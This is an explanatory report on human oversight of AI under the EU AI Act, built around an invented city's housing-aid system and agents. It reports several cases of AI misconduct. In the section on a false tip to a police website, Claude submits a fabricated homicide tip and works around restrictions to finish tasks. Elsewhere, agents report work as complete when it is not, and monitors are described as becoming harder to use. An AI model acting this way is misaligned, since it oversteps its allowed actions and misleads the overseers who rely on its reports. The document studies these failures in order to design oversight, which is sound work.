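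The AI Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent still meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, so one that recalculates housing aid comes fully under Article 14. As of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on applying the Act to agents.

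### What changes with an agent

Suppose the invented city adds an agent for households that report a change, such as a new job or a child moving out. The agent reads the message, gathers documents, recalculates the aid, changes the payment and sends a letter. It handles 40 cases a day and takes about 25 actions in each, or about 1,000 actions a day.

The overseer has no single output to override. If the agent picks an outdated payslip in its fourth action, it may then calculate correctly from the wrong income and describe the result accurately in the letter. Even if each action is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 22% of cases, or roughly nine households a day, will contain at least one error.

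An agent's early actions may be irreversible. To get a missing payslip, for example, it might write to the employer, who then learns that the employee receives housing aid. An override cannot undo this disclosure, which happens before there is a decision for anyone to review.

An agent's steps are not fixed in advance. It may search the tax register in one case and write to the landlord in another, so the provider cannot test every possible sequence of steps before selling the system.

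### The objection to Article 14(4)

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is difficult to establish for agents. In their view, the provision takes for granted that overseers can follow the system's behaviour in real time, and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They give several reasons to doubt this:

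- Agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions.
- An automatic kill switch needs somebody to specify the triggering events beforehand, which is often impossible for an agent in unfamiliar situations.
- Rolling a system back requires a safe state to return to, and an irreversible action may leave none.
- Close oversight is expensive and can cancel the benefit of an agent, which is that it works by itself.

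To illustrate the difficulty, they describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its language model, Claude, run a small office vending machine. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. The business had lost money by the end of the month, and no single sale accounted for the loss.

The first and last reasons clearly apply to the invented city. If caseworkers spent one minute on each of the 1,000 actions, they would need almost 17 hours a day, and the city might as well process the cases by hand.

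The point about kill switches is weaker, because Article 14(4)(e) requires a stop that a person can use, and a person does not need a list of triggers to use it, though they do have to notice that something is wrong. A city can also prevent the agent from taking irreversible actions. The argument therefore shows that a public body cannot give an agent unlimited freedom and still comply with Article 14(4), but it does not show that no agent can comply.

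Deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to include the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Gardhouse and colleagues also believe that the Act does not oblige deployers to implement these measures, but that reading is too narrow. However, the duty will require little of deployers if the provider's instructions contain little about oversight.

They also raise a concern that is harder to dismiss, which is that a company that builds an agent on someone else's language model may not know enough about the model to explain its behaviour, because the Act does not require model developers to disclose that much. The invented city would know even less. Before buying, the city should ask which model the agent uses, what the vendor knows about its failures, and whether the vendor will tell it if the model changes.

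### From whole systems to single actions

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field in which it operates, the external actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents are designed similarly. The provider's basic task is therefore to make a complete list of the external actions the agent can take, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

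Article 14(3) ties oversight to risk, autonomy and context, which differ between reading a file and cutting off a payment, even when the same agent does both within a minute. A public body should therefore choose the kind of oversight for each action. Applying "human on the loop" oversight to the whole agent would be too lax for some actions and needlessly strict for others.

An inventory helps only if it stays accurate. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The invented city could reduce this risk by keeping the model version fixed and not letting the agent apply what it learned from one household to the next.

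### Setting limits before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that reacting to an agent's actions is not enough. Intervening in each action defeats the purpose of the agent, while reviewing overall patterns may come too late to prevent harm. They propose setting limits in advance, which develops Baum and Laux's idea of anticipatory oversight.

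The people responsible write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, inspect what it did and then improve the agenda. For the invented city, the agenda could contain:

- **Purposes:** recalculate aid correctly and promptly after a household reports a change.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the agent may read tax records but may not contact employers by itself.
- **Considerations:** nobody should lose a home because a document arrived late.
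- **Escalation triggers:** the agent hands over the case if the household mentions an eviction notice or the documents contradict each other.

The considerations are included because an agent can follow every rule and still produce a bad result. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a researcher's calendar. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The city's agent might likewise close each case in which a household has not replied within 14 days. Only a review of many cases would show that most of these households have no internet access at home.

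The proposal makes three demands on the system, which Baum and colleagues match to the abilities in Article 14(4):

| Demand | What the system must allow | Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Articulability | People can write the agenda as reasons with exceptions, not only as a closed list of rules | (c) Interpret the output |
| Inspectability | People can compare the agent's actions with the agenda, in one case and across many | (a) Understand and monitor |
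| Modifiability | Changes to the agenda take effect reliably and soon, without retraining the model each time | (d) Override or reverse and (e) intervene or stop, together with technical limits and alarms |

They match none of the demands to point (b), which covers awareness of automation bias. This omission is significant because an agent can produce a fluent account of its reasons, and an overseer with 40 such accounts to read may be inclined to believe them.

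Baum and colleagues treat anticipatory oversight as the deployer's task by default. If the invented city writes a careless agenda or nobody reads the records, the city is at fault. If the software cannot apply a reasonable agenda or the agent does not follow it, the provider is answerable. If harm occurs even though everyone did their work properly, the city still owes the household an explanation but does not deserve blame. The city and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

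This account concerns moral responsibility, so it does not settle who has to pay compensation. It also covers only a single human principal, meaning the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and leaves institutions such as cities for later work. If five departments write an agenda together, there may be no one to defend it. The city should therefore name one official to approve the agenda and each change to it.

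The usual legal division between provider and deployer still applies, so the city sets the limits that the provider's software can enforce and assigns people to inspect the results.

This partly meets the objection. Overseers do not need to follow 1,000 actions in real time if they have set sensible limits beforehand and can read the patterns afterwards. But escalation triggers have the same weakness as kill switches, because someone has to foresee when they should go off. A general trigger such as "hand over unusual cases" works only if the system detects that a case is unusual. Overseers also cannot use an agenda to undo an irreversible action, only to forbid it beforehand.

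The proposal also depends on the agent respecting its limits. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in working agents, including reporting a task as complete when it was not. They accept that nobody should yet deploy a high-risk agent that cannot meet the three demands. They say that whether deploying one anyway would breach Article 14 depends on the individual case.

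They also warn that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control. Anticipatory oversight is therefore a useful addition for a public body, but people must still intervene during operation, and technical barriers must block actions that would do lasting harm.

### The false tip to a police website

A recent incident shows how much oversight depends on someone noticing an AI agent's unintended actions. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use, some of them on US government websites. The report lists four kinds of behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data.

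In one test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and sent a tip through the form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the website contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms.

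The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The tip did little damage, but this was not due to human oversight.

Anyone at Anthropic could have withdrawn the tip with a short message on the day it went out, but for 81 days nobody did. In the reaction-time test, the time taken to detect the error would have mattered more than everything else. If the invented city's agent had wrongly ended a household's aid on 18 July and nobody had noticed until 7 October, the household would have gone without three payments due on the first of the month.

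The incident also shows the risk of instructions that list what an agent must not do. The list looked careful but omitted the harmful action. A list of permitted actions is safer because it rules out any action that nobody thought of.

Even a complete list is not enough if the agent tries to get around restrictions. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely, and it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Removing the access was the sounder immediate response because it does not depend on Claude following an instruction.

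These were a developer's own tests, so they do not show how often an agent in a housing office would misbehave. But public bodies should not expect misbehaviour to become easier to notice as the technology improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this is happening with frontier models.

### Sorting the agent's actions by reversibility

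The invented city can start from the provider's inventory and ask of each action whether the city could undo it, until when, and what harm would remain. The result might look like this:

| Action | Can the city undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file and the tax record | There is nothing to undo, but the agent sees personal data | Runs by itself, only for open cases |
| Calculate a draft amount | Yes, at any time | Runs by itself, with an alert for unusual results |
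| Ask the household for a document | No, but a needless request does little harm | Runs by itself, with a fixed text and at most two requests |
| Ask an employer or landlord for a document | No, they learn that the household receives aid | A caseworker approves it first |
| Raise a payment | Easily until the payment run, with difficulty afterwards | Runs by itself, with a sample check before the payment run |
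| Reduce or end a payment, and send the letter | Not fully, since the household may give up its flat | A caseworker approves both together |
| Delete a document | No | The agent has no permission |

The city should require approval for irreversible actions that could do real harm, but not for every irreversible action. Reminders can't be unsent, yet a caseworker who had to approve each one would have less time for the reductions. For harmless actions like these, a cap on their number is usually enough. The cap is needed because thirty needless reminders in a night would be more than a nuisance.

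Whether a change can be reversed also depends on when the agent makes it. If the payment run is on Thursday evening, caseworkers have three days to correct a change made on Monday but only a few hours to correct one made on Thursday afternoon. The city could stop automatic changes a day before the run so that caseworkers have time to check every change.

Suppose the agent's 40 daily cases include 12 reductions and four requests to employers or landlords. At 15 minutes for each reduction and five for each request, caseworkers would need 3 hours and 20 minutes a day to review them, compared with almost 17 hours to glance at every action. The city still needs a legal basis for the changes the agent makes without approval.

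### Permissions and checkpoints

The city should enforce these choices in the connected systems as well as in the agent's instructions, so that the agent cannot get around them through the text it generates. Nannini and colleagues list limiting an agent's privileges outside the language model among the challenges particular to agents. In the housing office, the email system could deliver the agent's messages only to the address in the household's file, and the payment system could accept a reduction only with a caseworker's approval.

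An approval should cover one exact action. If a caseworker approves a reduction to €250 and the agent recalculates the amount afterwards, the approval should lapse. Caps on actions, such as a limit of two reminders, should apply to the whole case, because otherwise an agent could send two more reminders each time it restarts the case.

The city should also check with the provider before it adds a permission, such as access to the payment system, because the new permission could be a substantial modification.

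A checkpoint is where the agent must stop until a check succeeds. The best places for checkpoints are after the agent has gathered the documents, because every later step depends on them, and before the first action that could do lasting harm. An invented case shows why both are necessary. A father who receives €300 a month reports that he has changed jobs and now earns less.

1. **Monday, 9 a.m.** The agent reads his message and finds no payslip from the new job. It tries to write to the employer, but the email system holds the message for approval. A caseworker rejects it and asks the father instead.
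2. **Tuesday, 2 p.m.** The father uploads a payslip for €1,300. The agent adds €600 from an old payslip for the job he has left and arrives at an income of €1,900.
3. **Tuesday, 2.01 p.m.** At the first checkpoint, the software detects payslips from two employers and alerts a caseworker, who removes the old one.
4. **Tuesday, 3 p.m.** The agent discards everything it derived from the wrong income, starts again from the checkpoint and calculates aid of €380.
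5. **Tuesday, 3.01 p.m.** Because this is an increase, the agent changes the payment without approval. It sends the letter only after the payment system has confirmed the new amount.

Without the first checkpoint, the agent would have proposed a reduction. The reduction would have needed a caseworker's approval, but the arithmetic would have been correct and the explanation plausible. The mistake was in the choice of documents, which a hurried caseworker might not have opened.

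Checkpoints also make it easier to stop the agent safely. When an overseer stops it, some cases will be half finished, perhaps with a payment changed but no letter sent. The software should return each case to its last checkpoint if nothing irreversible has happened since, and pass the others to a caseworker with a list of the actions already taken. Existing aid continues in the meantime. Most cases then have the safe state that Gardhouse and colleagues fear an agent may lack, although letters already sent cannot be recalled.

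Finally, the city should not rely on the agent's own account of its actions. If the agent reports 28 increases but the payment system has recorded only 25, three households may be waiting for money that the agent has marked as paid. The city would find them by comparing the agent's reports with the payment and mail systems' records every day. If the vendor cannot support this comparison, the agent should only prepare drafts, and caseworkers should make the payments and send the letters.

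## Choosing and training the overseers

An override helps a household only if the overseer can tell a wrong refusal from a correct one. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but the Act sets no curriculum, exam or number of hours. A public body therefore has to decide what training to give based on the work its overseers will do.

### Three kinds of knowledge

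Competence is best read as what a person can do, and training as what the deployer does to make sure they can do it with the system they oversee. An overseer needs to know the subject, the system and their own tendency to rely on the system too much.

A caseworker needs all three to correct the refusal in the case of the mother whose back pay the invented system counted as regular income. The caseworker has to know that one-off income does not count towards the limit. It also helps to know that the system often misreads back pay, even when its confidence score is high. Finally, the caseworker must bother to open the payslip, even if the last 30 refusals were all correct.

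Housing law takes months or years to learn, while a caseworker can learn the system's typical errors in a few days. The city should therefore choose overseers for their knowledge of the subject and teach them the system. AESIA also expects people who evaluate a system's outputs to be properly trained in the work the system supports.

To decide which files to open, caseworkers need specific knowledge of the system, such as that it confuses back pay with salary. A general warning that AI can make mistakes does not help them do this. The city can take such facts from the instructions for use at first, and later from the refusals that its own caseworkers have corrected.

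### A competence profile for three roles

Article 14(4) lists five things the provider must enable overseers to do, so it also shows what overseers must be capable of. The invented housing office has three oversight roles. Caseworkers review individual decisions, a shift lead is responsible for stopping the system, and a technical monitor watches the daily figures and the logs.

| Ability | Caseworker | Shift lead | Technical monitor |
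|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Knows which applications the system tends to get wrong | Recognises when several odd refusals have a common cause | Knows the normal range of refusals and can trace a change |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Reads the documents before the system's outcome | Notices when colleagues confirm refusals without opening files | Does not take a lack of alerts as proof that all is well |
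| (c) Interpret the output | Can explain a refusal and its score to the household | Can tell a borderline decision from a faulty one | Can check whether 90% of refusals with a confidence of 0.9 are correct |
| (d) Override or reverse | Can decide the case without the system and undo a refusal's effects | Can take a whole group of cases away from the system | Can find every decision that a fault has affected |
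| (e) Intervene or stop | Can stop the system in an emergency | Can choose between holding refusals and a full stop, and carry out either | Can confirm that payments are continuing during the stop |

The technical monitor needs to know some housing law, even though they do not have to decide applications. If refusals rise from 50 to 70 on the day a lower income limit takes effect, the system may be working correctly. Someone who knows only the software could raise a false alarm, or mistake a real fault for the effect of a rule change.

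The shift lead has to decide with incomplete information whether to stop the system. Eight strange refusals by 11 a.m. could be a coincidence or the start of a serious fault, and stopping the system completely would leave 80 applications a day waiting. An experienced caseworker is probably better suited to this role than an IT manager, because the decision depends on how a wrong refusal or a delay would affect a household.

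AESIA separates similar roles in its example of a system for granting aid. The officials who grant the aid receive plain-language information on the system's accuracy and whether it treats similar families alike. The technicians receive the same information in technical terms. This is sensible, because a caseworker should also hear about a drop in accuracy that the monitor has found.

The Act does not specify whether every overseer needs all five abilities. Since Article 14(4) uses the plural "natural persons", a team can reasonably divide most of them, as long as somebody covers each one whenever the system is issuing decisions. However, everyone who reviews outputs needs to be aware of automation bias, because any reviewer can over-rely on the outputs.

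Laux and Ruschemeier mention two selection measures from general research on bias: testing people's susceptibility before appointing them and making teams more diverse. A public body should be careful with such tests, because no standard test for automation bias exists and psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias predicts behaviour. Asking candidates to decide ten closed files and explain each decision would be more useful.

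### What "awareness" of automation bias requires

Product laws do not usually require a state of mind such as awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU rule that requires anyone to make a person aware of a cognitive bias, so lawyers have no precedent to follow. They still argue that providers must meet the standard of effective oversight, so a warning that nobody takes in is not enough.

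American courts are one source of ideas, because reformers have tried to reduce racial and gender bias there. Their proposals include on-screen reminders, slower decisions and records that can reveal patterns. But automation bias differs from prejudice in that psychologists see it mainly as a problem of attention. A general diversity course would therefore do little for the hypothetical city's caseworkers, though slowing their decisions might help.

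If awareness is not enough, Laux and Ruschemeier think the law would require measures that research has shown to reduce the bias itself. They want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research, so that providers and ideally deployers have to keep up with it. A small housing office could hardly follow the psychological literature, so their alternative, a checklist approved by psychologists, is more practical.

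The Act names automation bias only in the provider's obligations, although the deployer controls many of its assumed causes, such as inadequate training and, through the rota, tiredness. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this to the Act's origins in product safety law, which focuses on the companies that supply products. The legislators discussed giving users more responsibility for oversight, but Article 14 does not reflect this. The European Parliament had stressed in an earlier opinion that overcoming automation bias requires oversight based on appropriate training, but the Act's recitals no longer contain that explanation.

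The invented city should not wait for the provider to deal with the problem. If caseworkers have two minutes per file, they will not have time to act on even an excellent on-screen warning.

**Proving bias.** If a caseworker in the invented city confirms a wrong refusal, they may have relied too much on the system, misunderstood a rule or misread a blurred payslip, and a single decision rarely shows which. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that proving a bias usually takes many decisions, and that recreating the office as an experiment would probably cost too much.

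The right decision can also be unclear. In their example, a hiring system's provider considers the system unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer may still consider this fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on such a threshold. Housing aid decisions have clearer answers where an income limit decides the case, but not where an official has to judge hardship.

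Even if someone proves the bias, a court may be unable to tell whether the screen or the workload caused it, and therefore whether the provider or the city is in breach. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that expert testimony is the only workable kind of proof for now. An expert could examine what overseers learned about the bias and how quickly they decided. If the city's log showed 50 refusals confirmed in 20 minutes, an average of 24 seconds each, the city would struggle to defend its oversight.

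### Does training or background help?

There is little direct evidence on how well training overseers works. Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports the economic researcher Johannes Walter's view that training is not always foolproof. Judges, for example, have extensive legal training, but Walter knew of little research on what improves their judgement of AI advice.

A recent comparison of future army officers with civilians is encouraging but hard to interpret. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) surveyed cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, whose education covers AI and high-stakes decisions, and compared them with members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

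Participants looked at an aircraft for up to ten seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. After five practice tasks, each person completed ten more. The main results come from the five easier tasks among those ten, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

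| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice tasks | 77% | 52% |
| Score for AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Education in science or technology | 59% | 36% |
| Men | 72% | 43% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all tasks counted, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also estimated that cadets followed the AI in 8.3% of cases when its advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, AI background and several other differences. The cadets therefore still made this error less than half as often.

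The figures for correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only tasks in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But their totals, 516 tasks for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are close to the totals the design would produce for all easier tasks with AI advice (about 524 and 1,560). The 44.4% and 45.1% may therefore include many cases in which participants were already right and had no reason to change their answer. These figures are too uncertain to support the conclusion that nearly half of all overseers reject good advice.

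Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference, because they had no group of untrained cadets for comparison. West Point also selects its students, and AI tools spread widely in the three years between the surveys. Measured AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that cadets did better simply because they knew more about AI.

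Skill at the task may have played a part. The public scored 52% in the practice tasks, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers. This explanation is speculative, because the adjusted analysis found no separate effect of practice scores. It would fit the advice to choose overseers who can decide a case without the system.

The experiment's main limitation for the invented city is that it tested only whether people follow wrong advice. It could not test whether they fail to act when the system raises no alert, which is the greater danger with a human on the loop.

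The cadets' response to information about testing is still useful for designing a course. They changed their answer in 8.5% of tasks when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Caseworkers should learn to make such distinctions too. In the invented system, for example, refusals are wrong far more often than grants, so caseworkers should be much more suspicious of refusals.

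Kahn and colleagues also draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to check outputs independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn found a pattern similar to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their ability. A one-hour introduction to AI could therefore leave caseworkers more confident without making them better at finding errors. They should spend most of their training time practising on real files.

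### How Article 4 fits in

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 covers far more people than Article 26(2). It applies to any AI system, including an office chatbot, and to contractors as well as employees. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

Until July 2026, Article 4 required organisations to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus reduced this to a duty to support its development. The European Parliament and Council explained that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. Neither reason is very relevant to people who oversee high-risk systems, which is a further argument against reading the softer wording into Article 26(2).

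*AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that Article 4 requires no standard course, external certificate or AI officer. It recommends building knowledge in three stages: the basics of data and AI, then the organisation's role and the technology it uses, then training for specific roles. In the invented city, everyone who deals with housing-aid applications, including the staff who answer the telephone, could complete the first two stages. The overseers' training under Article 26(2) would begin at the third stage.

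Organisations that do little still face some risk under the softer wording. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. It recommends recording the content, length and participants of each measure.

### A training plan for the housing office

The following plan gives the hours for each role in the invented city. It assumes the caseworkers and shift lead already know housing law.

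| Part | Legal basis | Caseworker | Shift lead | Monitor | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI basics and the city's duties | Article 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Housing-aid rules, especially where the system makes errors | Article 26(2) | 4 | 4 | 8 | Decide five closed files without the system |
| The system's limits, typical errors and scores | Article 26(2) with 14(4)(a) and (c) | 6 | 6 | 10 | Explain three outputs in plain language |
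| Overriding and reversing | Article 26(2) with 14(4)(d) | 4 | 4 | 2 | Reverse a refusal in a test copy, including the payment |
| Stopping and restarting | Article 26(2) with 14(4)(e) | 1 | 4 | 3 | Carry out a safe stop in a test copy |
| Automation bias and excessive distrust | Article 26(2) with 14(4)(b) | 6 | 6 | 4 | Review practice files, some with planted errors |
| **Total hours** | | **24** | **27** | **30** | |

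The law requires only some of this. The city must take measures on AI literacy, and its overseers must have the competence and training their task requires. The city must also provide any course that the provider's instructions for use prescribe. Using the five abilities as a syllabus is an interpretation, though a plausible one, and the part on automation bias relies on Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the two articles together.

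The hours, the assessments and the division between roles are matters of judgement. A simpler system might need half the time, and a caseworker who has never handled housing aid would need far more. AESIA's non-binding guide supports the general approach. It recommends training people on the system's design, the monitoring screens and risk management, and assessing whether they have understood the training.

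The assessments should use tasks from the job, because someone can define automation bias correctly in a quiz and still confirm every refusal. For the practice files, the assessor should count both the errors a caseworker misses and the correct refusals they overturn. Otherwise, a caseworker who overturned every refusal would get full marks. Anyone who fails should practise and try again before the city appoints them, because Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, not just to have attended a course.

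For twelve caseworkers, two shift leads and two monitors, the plan takes 402 hours, or about 57 working days of seven hours. The city should include these hours in the cost of the system and schedule them before launch.

**Refreshers.** An update can make good training misleading. Suppose a new version of the invented system handles back pay correctly but begins to miscount children who live with each parent in turn. Caseworkers who have learned to look for back pay will check the wrong part of the file. AESIA advises paying special attention to training when a new version changes the data or the model. The Act sets no interval, but the city could use the following rules:

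- If only the wording or layout changes, caseworkers receive a short note with pictures of the new screen.
- If the model, the data or the housing-aid rules change, every overseer attends a two-hour session before the new version goes live. The best material is a set of old applications that the two versions decide differently.
- If a function changes, such as the stop, the overseers who use it repeat that part of the assessment.
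- If nothing changes for a year, everyone still spends four hours practising, because people forget functions that they rarely use.

If the provider has to install an urgent fix overnight, before a training session can be held, the shift lead should brief the caseworkers the next morning. The city should hold all refusals that the fix could affect until a trained person has reviewed them.

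## Giving overseers authority, time and support

A caseworker who recognises a wrong refusal may still let it stand, because a manager has to sign every correction or because forty more files are waiting. Article 26(2) therefore requires that overseers have authority and support as well as competence and training, but the Act defines neither authority nor support. The best clue is in Recital 91, which says overseers need the authority "to properly fulfil those tasks". On this reading, rank matters little. Overseers must be able to reverse a refusal alone, and even a junior caseworker who can do so has enough authority for the job.

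### What authority consists of

Overseers of an autonomous system with override need the power to change its decisions and to stop it, and protection from penalties for doing either.

**Changing a decision.** A similar test applies under the GDPR. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), whoever oversees an automated decision needs the authority and competence to change it. A login that can reverse refusals is not enough, because public bodies usually also have internal rules on who may sign which decisions. If these rules allow only the head of unit to withdraw an issued decision, the body has to amend them.

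Getting a superior's approval can also take longer than the household can wait. If the head of unit deals with overrides at a weekly meeting, a correction can take seven days, but the landlord in the earlier example waits only 48 hours. The head of unit can still check overrides afterwards. For grave cases, the city may want a second person to agree beforehand, but it should then require this for confirming a refusal as well as for overriding it, so that agreeing with the system is not the easier choice.

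The city has to protect staff who stop the system, even when the stop turns out to be a mistake. Suppose the invented office's shift lead stops it over the eight strange refusals mentioned earlier, and they prove to be a coincidence. The office loses a few hours. If the city then reprimands the lead, the next one will probably wait for twenty strange refusals, and by then a real fault would have harmed many more households.

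**Protection from penalties.** The AI Act does not expressly protect overseers from being penalised for doing their job, but the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, does. Article 10(2) of the directive requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" for oversight and to give overseers the authority to override automated decisions. It also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

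Despite this contrast, the AI Act does not leave staffing and protection entirely to the deployer's discretion, because a caseworker who expects a penalty for overriding the system cannot properly oversee it. A deployer could still argue otherwise, since the EU's legislators evidently knew how to require both. The contrast also matters in a dispute, because a caseworker in the invented city could not point to any sentence in the AI Act that forbids a bad appraisal, and would have to rely on national employment law or a written promise from the city.

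### How targets and hierarchy cancel authority

In an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that the Act requires a person who can override the system, but that person gets penalised for doing so. An ordinary output target can penalise overrides without anyone intending it.

Suppose the invented city expects each reviewer to finish 24 files in six hours, at 15 minutes each. Correcting a wrong refusal takes another 20 minutes, mostly for calls to other offices. A reviewer who overrides three refusals spends an hour on the corrections and finishes only 20 files, while a colleague who confirms everything finishes all 24. The city allows overrides, but its monthly statistics make the better reviewer look 17% less productive.

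The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes how Australia's national Robodebt scheme, between 2016 and 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and had the power and understanding to override them, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put volume above accuracy.

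Staff may also follow what they believe their employer wants. The EDPS cites experiments in which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied how 1,400 professionals made human resources and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and employees tended to put the company's interests above fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. A housing office has no profits to protect, but its caseworkers usually know when the budget is tight, and some may hesitate to overturn refusals even if no one has told them to let refusals stand.

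Managers can also take away overseers' authority more openly, as local managers in Poland did when they prohibited overrides. A whole committee can lack authority too. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An ethics board in the invented city would have the same weakness if it could only comment on the housing-aid system.

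The city can make informal bans on overrides harder by allowing only one named official to restrict them, in writing and with reasons. It can also replace the target for files per person with a limit on how long a refusal may wait, and add staff when the wait grows too long. A quota for overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet it by overturning correct refusals.

### What a written mandate should contain

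The Act does not expressly require a written mandate, but a public body without one will find it hard to show what authority its overseers have. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether a caseworker may reverse a refusal.

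The EDPS recommends stating the power to override explicitly in the task description. It also recommends a documented way to settle disagreements, whether between two overseers or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence. A mandate for a caseworker in the invented city could read like this:

| Element | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Person and term | You review refusals for one year. Two named colleagues replace you when you are away. |
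| Task | You review the refusals that carry your name, and report anything that looks like a pattern. |
| Powers | You may override or reverse these decisions, take a case away from the system, and stop the system. You need nobody's approval. |
| Limits | You apply the housing-aid rules but may not change them. |
| Time | You receive at most 24 files a day, and fewer when you have errors to correct. You do not answer the telephone during reviews. |
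| Information | You may open the whole file, see the log for the case and contact the household. |
| Help | A lawyer and a technician answer urgent questions within two hours. |
| Disagreement | If a second reviewer disagrees with you, the shift lead decides the same day and records why. |
| Protection | Overrides and stops in good faith, and the time they take, do not count against you. |
| Shortage | If you lack the time to review a file, you return it as "not reviewed", and the head of the office decides what happens to it. |

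The row on the task gives each file one reviewer so that it is clear who is answerable. Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system with two designated overseers. Writing down the roles revealed a risk that responsibility would become diffuse, with neither overseer clearly answerable. Overseers themselves also want a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities, which was one of the four needs that Faas and colleagues identified in their workshops.

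The person who signs the mandate must be able to grant everything in it. In the invented city, this is probably the head of the housing office, because a team leader cannot promise a lawyer's time. The team leader should sign too, since they write the appraisals. The city should review the mandate whenever an update changes the work.

### What support includes

PANELFIT's data protection guide *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* says that a reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned adds. Reviewers in the invented city therefore need the documents that the system did not use, such as a letter that arrived by post, as well as those it did.

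This can conflict with data protection, because the EDPS also wants the interface to mask sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need. The software could hide the diagnosis in a medical certificate by default and let the reviewer open it when the refusal depends on it. The log would record each time someone opened it.

Reviewers need named legal and technical contacts who must answer by a deadline. A reviewer may, for example, suspect that the system has misread a new rule on student income but not be sure what the rule means. An answer that takes three days comes too late if the household loses its flat in two. The technical contacts have to include someone at the provider, and the city should write this into the contract.

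Overseers can also help each other. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues wanted to exchange views with other overseers. If three reviewers each find one strange refusal, they may need only a ten-minute meeting to notice that all three involve back pay.

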